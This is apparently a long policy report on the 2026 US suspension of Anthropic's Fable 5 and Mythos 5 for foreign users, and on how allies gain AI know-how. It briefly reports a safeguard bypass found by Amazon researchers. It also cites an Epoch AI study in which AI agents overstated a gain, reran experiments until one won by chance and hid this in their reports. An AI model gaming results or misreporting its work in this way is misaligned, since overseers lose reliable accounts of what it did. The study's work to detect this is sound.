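Americans regained access first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The G7 had been using the same phrase, but Anthropic said these partners were all American organisations.

On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). In its own, longer list of commitments, the company also promises American officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national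 security, technical staff to work beside them, and computing power for their research. It lists nothing comparable for allied governments.

Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, in late May, but ENISA had access only by 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. At launch, only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, while customers in the United Arab Emirates could buy the safeguarded version, Fable 5.1, tbreak reported. Fable 5.1's successor, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, is also on general sale.

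The G7 does not appear to have turned its "trusted partners" idea into an agreed scheme. In practice, foreigners can buy the safeguarded model immediately, but they have to wait for talks between Anthropic and the US government before they get the less restricted one, if they get it at all. An ally cannot look up what it would have to do to qualify.

### The rules now

Formal American controls on models are looser than they were. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and put certain model weights under export control. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026 it formally repealed most of the rule, including the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote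 Access* (2026).

The lack of enforcement of the Diffusion Rule should not reassure allies much, because the administration was not enforcing it in June 2026 either when it suspended Fable 5. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, reports that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit. Countries in the lower tiers disliked the Diffusion Rule, with some reason, but under it each country could at least have known what access it had.

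The November rule also tightened controls on chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the purpose is to stop restricted users from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but generally exempts buyers with an American parent company. A Singaporean company that wants new chips to run an open-weight model will therefore need American permission, while an American company in Singapore may only have to be named in a report.

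### Why Washington acted

The best-documented explanation for the suspension is a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers found a way around some of them, and the government issued its order after learning of their report. The way the suspension ended supports this explanation. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases and American government researchers tested it.

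Anthropic accepted that the flaw existed but thought the response was excessive. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same results. The company had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but if it is right, foreigners could have got the same help from other models that evening.

The flaw also does not explain why the order depended on nationality, since an American criminal could have used it too. The government may have used the law it had at hand, and export controls restrict access by foreigners. It may also have been worried about China. The Next Web mentions concern that a China-linked group might use the flaw to reach the capabilities of Mythos, but it relies on anonymous sources. Such a concern would help explain the urgency. It might also explain the refusal to exempt allies, if officials feared that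 the group could work through accounts in Britain or Japan.

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had fought the Defense Department over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats this dispute as part of a wider attempt by Washington to show that it can control frontier AI. The limits on Mythos 5 were aimed at foreigners, but parts of the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service, also lost access, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

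Government concerns also forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages that month, so the quarrel can't be the whole explanation. Most likely the flaw prompted the order, and bad relations made officials more willing to issue it before talking to the company.

Which of these motives mattered most made little difference to the allies. Turkey could have stayed in the F-35 programme by not buying Russian missiles, but Britain and Japan had not caused the suspension of Fable 5 and could not have prevented it.

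### How much the allies lost

Most foreign users probably lost little. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been on sale for only three days, so hardly any organisation can have rebuilt its work around it. Customers went back to Claude Opus 4.8 or used another company's model. Greenberg Traurig expected more trouble for companies whose software automatically adopted the newest model, since they might depend on Fable 5 without having chosen it.

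The loss of Mythos 5 may have been more serious, because organisations were using Mythos models to protect real systems. The Straits Times reports that, before the order, Anthropic had given access to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water. Ya Libnan instead describes a planned expansion to 150 more organisations in those countries, so some of them may have been promised access but not yet received it.

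| User | What it lost | What it could use meanwhile | When access came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers abroad | Fable 5, after three days on sale | Claude Opus 4.8 and other companies' models | 1 July |
| American organisations in Glasswing | Mythos 5 | The same | From 26 June, for some |
| Foreign organisations in Glasswing | Mythos 5, or the promise of it | The same | Still under discussion on 30 June |
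| ENISA | An offer of Mythos, made in late May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which the EU already had | By 10 September |

Open-weight models were a reasonable substitute for many purposes. In the summer, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compared open and closed models on cyber tasks. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A delay of that length would matter little to a ministry that summarises documents, but it might matter to a power company defending its network against attackers with newer models.

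Another American model is an easier substitute, and it protects a customer if Anthropic has a technical failure or raises its prices. It offers much less protection against intervention by the US government, which can restrict both suppliers and slowed OpenAI's release in the same month.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how long customers took to switch. Changing the model's name in software can take minutes, but an organisation first has to find everywhere its systems use the old model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check a replacement against their promises to customers, data-handling rules, validation procedures and any industry regulations.

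Suppose a foreign bank needed four weeks for these checks. On 12 June it could not know whether the suspension of Fable 5 would last 19 days or two years, so it would have been sensible to start the checks at once and pay for them. With hindsight, the bank should have done nothing, because Fable 5 came back after 19 days.

Most allies' exposure in June was small, measured by monthly loss and replacement time, because older models were nearly as good and customers could get them immediately. The same order would have done far more damage after a year of ordinary use, when tax offices and hospitals would have built their procedures around Fable 5 and let the alternatives lapse.

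### What the allies had no right to

The allies had only remote access, with no right to notice or a hearing before the order took effect. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this did not give Britain a right to keep using the model.

Under the June order, a foreign defence ministry with a lawful copy of a model's weights would probably have needed American permission to give it to another country, or even to a company at home. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for "reexport" and "in-country transfer" as well as export. The two quoted terms cover passing on something that has already left the United States.

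The treatment of Anthropic's foreign employees should worry anyone planning a joint project. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Some of the people who built Fable 5 presumably lost access to it that Friday because of their nationality.

If a partner state sent 50 engineers to work in an American laboratory, a similar order could stop their work overnight. The partner would lose both its access to the model and its best chance to learn. Before the project starts, it could ask for an export licence covering its staff and a promise that the licence will last as long as the project. Even then, a later American government could revoke it.

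### Access for government testers

Testers such as the AI Security Institute need access to a model before its release, often with some safeguards removed, to look for dangerous capabilities. On 16 June a British minister told the Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had both Mythos and Fable before their release. The dates in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* show that the institute was running Mythos 5 in late July.

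Anthropic then reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the institute access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, following the Financial Times, says this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that a British government source said the institute had definitely not tested the model.

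The institute's publications are consistent with the report. Its list in late November included work on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but not on Mythos 5.1. The omission is weak evidence, because the government has refused to give a running commentary on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Cabinet Office's reply to ITPro is stronger evidence, because it did not say that the institute had tested Mythos 5.1 and instead cited the institute's test of Astra the week before.

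Anthropic declined to explain its decision. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for it. Their suspicion became more plausible later in September, when a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Trump administration had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). But OpenAI had let the institute test Astra at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, so the request may have come later, or the two companies may have responded to it differently.

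Washington dropped the request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that American developers may again give the institute early access without upsetting the administration. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister who had lobbied for the change, told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

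Britain's skill at testing probably helped. The institute is the best-funded government body of its kind, and in July it evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart, so the United States also gains from working with it. Close intelligence ties may have mattered just as much, as they seem to have for Australia in the F-35 programme. Britain regained permission for at most a few hundred specialists to examine new models, but its hospitals and companies got no assurance that they could keep using them.

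### What allies can bargain with

President Emmanuel Macron argued at the G7 summit that restricting access would hurt American companies, because nobody would buy AI that someone might shut off at any moment (Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). His argument is reasonable, but sales do not yet support it. Anthropic's $17 billion quarter began on the day Fable 5 became available again. Customers evidently still preferred a very good model, despite the risk of losing access, to a weaker but more dependable one.

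Allies may still prepare to stop relying on American models. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so this view suits its business. In Britain, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski are more cautious in a University of Surrey white paper. They consider it almost impossible for the country to compete directly with the United States and China, and look for cheaper ways to keep some freedom of action.

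Allies have more direct power over chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced ones, and it gets their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. In theory, the Netherlands could respond to an American ban on models by banning exports of the machines. But the machines already in factories would keep printing chips for some time, and because many of them are in Taiwan, the ban would hurt another partner first. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which Washington could withhold. The threat might deter a cut-off lasting years, but it was no use in a dispute that lasted less than three weeks.

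European governments did not use even their milder forms of pressure. In late June, while the controls were still in force, the EU and several European states joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. They could have made regaining access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a condition of signing, but they seem not to have done so, perhaps because they judged that they needed the minerals and chips more. By contrast, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls, so that all of them would apply similar standards and none would have rules imposed on it.

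The strongest substitutes outside American control are Chinese open-weight models, but these may not remain available either, because Beijing is reportedly considering its own limits on exporting them. Under such limits, a ministry running DeepSeek V4-Pro on its own computers would keep the model but get no successor. If the model is four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks today, it would be 16 to 19 months behind after a year without a replacement.

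## Know-how and the capacity to absorb it

A state that loses its only supplier must make the next model itself or fall further behind. Making it requires know-how, which is the ability to design, build, repair and improve a system as well as use it. A partner can send drawings, code or machines within weeks, but know-how takes years to pass on, and some recipients never acquire it, however generous the partner.

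### What the documents leave out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, the part of know-how that is not written down and often cannot be. He summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists cannot explain how they stay upright, and a beginner could not learn to ride just by reading a perfect explanation.

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory in Quebec announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that seemed simple to build. Harry Collins, a British sociologist looking for tacit knowledge in physics laboratories, studied British laboratories that tried to copy it (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Nobody succeeded using written sources alone. Every scientist who got a laser working had been in contact with someone who already had one, and advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

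Part of the difficulty was the length of a wire. The circuit diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams do not show lengths. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that a scientist working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the capacitor held close to the electrode on a metal frame.

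In a later case, replication took much longer. Around 1980, Russian physicists measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, but Western laboratories could not repeat the measurement until 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. For example, the thread that held the crystal needed a trace of grease, which one Russian physicist supplied by drawing the thread across the bridge of his nose.

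When explaining their work, experts may leave something out because it is secret, because they do not know which step a newcomer will find hard, or because they have not noticed that one of their habits matters. A contract can oblige a partner to disclose its secrets, but not habits whose importance its experts have not noticed. They usually discover such a habit when they watch a newcomer do the job differently and fail.

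MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, extended the argument to weapons, using the history of nuclear programmes and designers' recollections. Designers could not calculate everything, so they had to judge whether a change to a tested design was safe to make, and they learned this judgement from older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work stopped and the last designers retired without successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented. A state could still develop them, but it would have to redo much of the original work.

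The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but did not test a copy until 1949. Missing know-how explains only part of that delay, because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build a reactor.

An American experiment in the 1960s points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists, none of whom had worked on nuclear weapons, to design one from unclassified sources. Livermore's experts considered their design credible. However, the physicists never had to build it, and Livermore's staff worked out the results of their proposed tests for them. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists much else that a state would need, including nuclear material, processing plants and institutions able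 to manage a very large construction project. Capable newcomers can apparently do much of the design work on paper, and tacit knowledge seems to matter more once they start building.

### Why a recipient needs its own research

The three physicists could use what they read because they already had doctorates in physics. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, built a theory of firms on the same observation. They define absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it. They argue that it depends largely on what a firm already knows, and that a firm builds it partly by doing its own research.

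If an AI developer tells its partners that a training method cuts the cost of a training run by a tenth, a laboratory that trains its own models can test the method on a small one within days. It may find that the method works only on unusually clean data, or that the developer compared it with a poor alternative. A ministry that has never trained a model will not know what to ask and has to take the claim on trust.

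Research therefore gives a firm both new findings and the ability to understand other people's. A junior partner can benefit even from repeating work the senior partner has already done. Cohen and Levinthal also warn that a firm which stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to recognise an important advance, and so see even less reason to invest. Hiring consultants is only a partial remedy, because someone inside the firm still has to connect their advice to its work.

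The theory implies that the partner with the most to learn from a joint project is the least able to learn it. It also doesn't specify how much research is enough, so a small state can't use it to work out whether it needs 20 researchers or 2,000.

### Machines with and without training

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build copies of Soviet factories, supply them with its newest machinery and train their staff. The two governments then fell out, and in July 1960 Moscow withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then 98 of the programme's 304 steel plants had received machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither and were running on older Chinese equipment. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) uses annual plant records to follow all 304 until 2000.

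What a plant received depended largely on luck. Three plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were each supposed to get a copy of the same blast furnace in Volgograd. Baotou got both the furnace and the experts. Tangshan got only the furnace. Its experts were delayed, partly because their translators were slow to learn Chinese, and had to go home before they reached the plant. A fire in the Soviet Union destroyed Taiyuan's furnace. A foreign specialist who toured the plants in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and producing a lot of scrap.

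For the first two years, machinery alone made no measurable difference to output, probably because the staff struggled to operate it. The machinery-only plants' advantage over plants that had received nothing peaked at 12.0 per cent after seven years and was no longer measurable after 20. Plants that also received training produced 7.9 per cent more than the machinery-only plants after two years, 19.1 per cent more after 20 and 48.7 per cent more after 40.

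The gap kept growing because the trained plants could replace the Soviet equipment when it became obsolete. The experts were to spend an average of about three years in China, teaching engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as how to run the plant. They also encouraged plants to set up research laboratories. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had very little contact with foreign suppliers, the trained plants were more likely to adopt new steelmaking processes. Plants with only Soviet machinery were no more likely to do so than plants that had received nothing.

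The main weakness is the data, because managers in a planned economy had reasons to exaggerate their output. However, Giorcelli and Li used internal reports that other state firms could check against deliveries, and separate records of new technology show the same pattern. Giorcelli and Li also could not measure the effect of training alone, because no plant received training without machinery.

A copy of a model's weights is like the Soviet machinery, but may be out of date after about a year. A state AI project should not expect gains of 48.7 per cent from training its staff, and a three-year course in today's methods would probably be obsolete before it ended. But the steel plants succeeded over 40 years by learning to develop new methods rather than preserving Soviet ones, and an AI laboratory would need that ability much sooner.

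*The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) provides the missing comparison, because some of the Italian firms it studied received training without machines. Under an American programme in the 1950s, firms could apply to send managers to the United States, buy American machines with subsidised loans, or do both. In 1952 the US government unexpectedly cut the budget and limited the programme to five provinces. The study compared applicants in those provinces with firms elsewhere that had applied for the same help but did not receive it, using data on all 6,065 eligible firms.

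The firms that sent managers became 15 per cent more productive than their comparison group within a year and 49.3 per cent more productive over 15 years, according to Giorcelli's summary in Microeconomic Insights, *How management practices drive firms’ performance in the long run*. After 15 years, 90 per cent of them were still in business, against 68 per cent of the comparison group. The productivity gains from new machines levelled off after about ten years. Firms that got both gained more than the sum of the two separate effects. Machines alone mainly benefited firms that were already productive, as Cohen and Levinthal would have predicted.

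The managers learned established practices, such as maintaining machines regularly and keeping track of orders, from hosts whose government wanted the visitors to learn. A frontier AI developer has commercial reasons to keep its methods from visitors, and those methods are still changing. So the Italian results are good evidence that training can work without new equipment, but weak evidence about how much a visiting AI engineer would learn.

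Firms outside the programme learned very little from those inside it, perhaps because 88 per cent of the managers who went to America still worked for the same firm 15 years later. A state that sends one company's engineers to a joint laboratory may therefore improve that company but do little for anyone else.

Chinese carmaking is a useful test of whether firms learn from a foreign partner that is reluctant to share its know-how. China required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with domestic firms in return for access to its market. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the Chinese partners then made better cars under their own brands. If a foreign carmaker was strong on engines and weak on interiors, for example, a partner that was learning from it should have improved most on engines. The Chinese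 partners' cars did tend to have the same strengths as their foreign partners' cars.

The effect was modest, though. Affiliation with a foreign carmaker accounted for 8.3 per cent of the quality improvement in the Chinese partners' own models between 2001 and 2014, relative to those of unaffiliated Chinese firms. Knowledge also spread through workers who changed jobs and through parts suppliers, and unaffiliated firms could hire the same workers and use the same suppliers. The Chinese industry as a whole may therefore have learned much more from foreign carmakers than the 8.3 per cent figure reflects.

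For an AI project, this implies that a state will learn little from part-ownership of a laboratory alone, and that a ban on staff changing employers could block one of the main routes for spreading knowledge. The comparison is limited because engineers can learn a good deal from taking a car apart but much less from a model's weights, and because few states can offer a market as attractive as China's in return for know-how.

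### What is tacit in frontier AI

Nobody seems to have run a study like these on AI laboratories, but developers have published some revealing records. In 2022 Meta released its engineers' logbook for OPT-175B, a language model trained on about a thousand chips. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. At times the model also stopped learning properly, and the engineers had to decide whether the data, the hardware or the settings were at fault. They then went back to an earlier saved version and changed something before trying again. The logbook shows a newcomer what they did, but it is harder to learn from it what to do when the symptoms are different.

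Software has since replaced some of this skill. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day. Automated systems handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. Running a large cluster therefore takes less tacit knowledge than it did, at least for a partner that gets the software. Someone still has to write that software and deal with the failures it can't handle.

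Choosing the data, and how much of it to use, depends on experiments that outsiders seldom see. Meta built OPT largely to match OpenAI's GPT-3, whose size and general design OpenAI had published two years before, and got fairly close to its performance. But that same spring DeepMind showed that models like GPT-3 were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Meta had copied this flaw, which neither company had noticed. DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, was less than half the size of GPT-3, was trained on more than four times as much text, and performed better.

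Once DeepMind had published the result, anyone could use it. Much of the AI know-how that outsiders lack is secret rather than tacit, so a willing developer could write it down. Hugging Face did this for its FineWeb dataset in 2024, publishing its rules for filtering web pages and many of the experiments behind them. Before it negotiates, a junior partner should find out whether it lacks documents, which it can obtain by contract, or judgement, which it needs experienced people to teach.

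Staff moves suggest that people carry a lot of know-how with them. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and by September the company had released a small model that outperformed larger ones from Meta. The founders brought years of experience from two leading laboratories, but they also had ample funding and could build on published research.

DeepSeek is the best counterexample. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford found in 2025 that more than half of its researchers had never left China to study or work. But DeepSeek grew out of an investment fund that had already bought thousands of advanced chips and hired people to run them, so it had considerable absorptive capacity before it trained its first language model.

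Attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model had mixed results. Within weeks of its release in January 2025, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced its central training idea on a small model and a simple number puzzle, for about $30 of computing. Hugging Face tried to reconstruct the data and code that DeepSeek hadn't released. By that summer it had a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched one of DeepSeek's small versions, but had trained it on R1's own answers. Training a full-size R1 from scratch would have cost far more, so the fact that no outsider had done it doesn't prove that they lacked the know-how.

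China's AI industry as a whole also went from user to builder. In 2023 the start-up 01.AI topped a ranking of open models with a system that used some of the technology in Meta's LLaMA. The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* reported that industry insiders then put China at least a year behind the United States. By April 2026 DeepSeek put its V4 model only three to six months behind the leaders, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports. In *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*, Tobin credits a decade of government spending, including a network of state-financed laboratories that often work with the large technology companies, though American officials explain the progress less favourably.

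### Distillation

A developer can distil a stronger model by training on its answers, and so copy some of its behaviour without knowing how the original developer produced it. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a Chinese example. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to improve Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could do this without OpenAI's training method because they had a capable model to start from and the skill to pick out useful answers.

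In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six China-based AI companies of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is generally legitimate, but they describe it as the core of these companies' strategy and a breach of the American developers' terms. A separate Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had also trained systems on American models' answers.

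Chinese officials had already responded to the complaint in July, at talks in Chengdu. They defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

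Some of the American case is persuasive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that US agencies dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was never a fair estimate of what another state would have to spend.

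But distillation cannot be the whole explanation. Developers in dozens of other countries could buy answers from the same American models, and hardly any of them came as close to the frontier. Chinese laboratories have also produced methods that others use, such as GRPO, a training technique that DeepSeek published in 2024 and Western researchers soon adopted. Most likely, distillation saved Chinese companies time and money because they already had the chips and researchers to use it.

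The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may do less original work and wait for breakthroughs by whoever has the stronger model. The supplier of that model can also interfere with distillation. The American agencies advise companies to vary their models' answers, or to move suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them.

A contractual right to distil is still worth having for a junior partner. The partner could distil the large joint model into a small one that does a few important jobs on the partner's own computers, which would give it a better fallback if it lost access to the joint model. Its engineers would also get some practice in post-training, but they would learn very little about starting a large training run or rescuing one that is failing.

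### AI agents in place of experts

AI research agents could change the problem more fundamentally by supplying the missing expertise themselves. To test whether they can, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new post-training method (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). It compared their work with SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

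OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. A more generous calculation gives 35 per cent, but it does not account for Sol's method making training much slower. Anthropic's Fable 5 did not improve performance, although its output included a claim that it had.

Newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the SDPO paper and retained details of it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt after several failed experiments. Much like the physicists with the circuit diagram, they had a written account of something that worked but could not fully reproduce it.

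Both original models reran almost identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's report mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's did not mention it at all. Epoch AI's researchers caught it because they knew what to check, but a ministry without such experts might have adopted a useless method. For now, a state needs absorptive capacity to learn from AI agents as well as from partners.

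This was one test of one method, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. But an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues found a similar pattern. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the study gave agents six days, chips and a $3,000 budget for each of two questions from unpublished AI papers. The agents read the literature, set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They were much worse at deciding which idea deserved a week of computing and when to abandon one that was failing. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the agents' results 2 and 1 out of 6. These reviewers may have preferred their own approach, but they also found unsupported conclusions and badly designed experiments.

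The agents could do most of what a person could specify in advance, but lacked the kind of judgement that MacKenzie and Spinardi described in weapons designers. If that remains true, a junior partner will need fewer programmers and cluster engineers than the early developers did, but will still need some experienced researchers to direct the agents and check their work. If agents acquire that judgement, access to the best agents may matter more than training people.

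Better agents already speed up human researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The experiment did not compare experts with beginners, so it does not show whether agents help beginners catch up. It does suggest that a partner restricted to older models will do its own research more slowly, and so take longer to become independent.

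A state that relied on American agents would also need American permission to keep using them. Washington could suspend the agents as it suspended Fable 5 in June. OpenAI's terms also restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic restricts training competing systems without its consent. A junior partner would probably need an exemption to use either company's agents to build its own frontier model.

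## Arrangements for passing on know-how and their results

How much a junior partner learns from a joint project depends largely on what its engineers get to do. Arrangements have ranged from designing an aircraft together to delivering machines that the customer is not allowed to open.

### The main arrangements

In a joint design team, engineers from both partners work on the same unfinished design, usually in one building. The junior partner's engineers see which ideas fail and hear why more experienced colleagues reject others. This arrangement passes on more know-how than any other, and it is the hardest for a supplier to limit, because colleagues working on the same problem will talk about it.

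Under a long secondment, the junior partner's staff join the supplier's teams. According to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995), Boeing trained about 200 Japanese engineers and let them work on the 777 airliner in its American design offices for about two years. American officials thought Japan benefited more commercially from such work than from the fighter it was then developing with American help. But a secondee usually learns the work of one department, and their home organization may not have an equivalent.

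Licensed production often proceeds in stages. In the 1990s, South Korea bought 12 finished F-16 fighters, assembled 36 more from kits, and then manufactured 72. Its factories learned to make and inspect parts to a very high standard, but they worked from drawings, which seldom record why the designer chose one shape over another.

A supplier can also assign the junior partner a complete subsystem, such as a radar or a cockpit display. The partner then goes through the whole cycle of design, testing and repair for that part, but learns much less about systems integration, the work of making all the parts function together. American officials told GAO that integration is an art engineers learn only through costly trial and error.

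Access to source code may mean permission to read it, to change it, or both. From 2010, British specialists at a centre in Banbury inspected the code for telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Eight years later they still could not confirm that the equipment ran the code they had inspected. Under escrow, a third party holds the code and releases it to the customer if the supplier stops providing the service. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the right to use them if necessary. Escrow protects a customer only if the customer has people who could run and repair the code as soon as they receive it.

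With black-box supply, the customer learns to operate and maintain the equipment, and the supplier keeps the rest.

| Arrangement | Know-how it passes on | What the supplier usually keeps | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint design team | Judgement about the whole design, including rejected options | Background IP from earlier projects | Choosing the data and settings together before the main training run |
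| Long secondment | One team's working methods | Other teams' work | Staff inside the senior partner's training team |
| Staged licensed production | Manufacturing and quality control | Reasons for the design | Repeating a finished training recipe at increasing scale |
| Complete subsystem | Full design cycle for one part | Systems integration | Building the joint model's speech or translation component |
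| Source-code access or escrow | Whatever the recipient can work out by reading and running the code | Experience of writing it | Training code, with or without the right to change it |
| Black-box supply | Operation and routine maintenance | Design and manufacture | A hosted or encrypted model |

### Japan's FS-X

In 1985 Japan's defence researchers announced that the country could develop an advanced fighter for about $1 billion, apart from the engine. The US government wanted Japan to use an American aircraft. In November 1988, after long talks, Japan agreed to base its new fighter, the FS-X, on the F-16. Japan paid for the whole development programme and led it, but American companies were to get 40 per cent of the work.

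In return, the United States released F-16 design data. Its earlier F-16 agreements with other countries had covered only the data needed to build, operate and maintain the aircraft. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the main Japanese contractor, paid Lockheed a $60 million licence fee, part of which was for the right to use the design data.

The main thing Washington withheld was the source code for the flight-control software, as GAO's *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment* recorded early in the programme. Like the F-16, the FS-X was deliberately unstable so that it could turn quickly, and it needed a computer to make constant small corrections to keep it in the air. Washington would allow use of the F-16's software only if Lockheed adapted it in the United States with minimal Japanese participation, and Japan decided to write its own instead.

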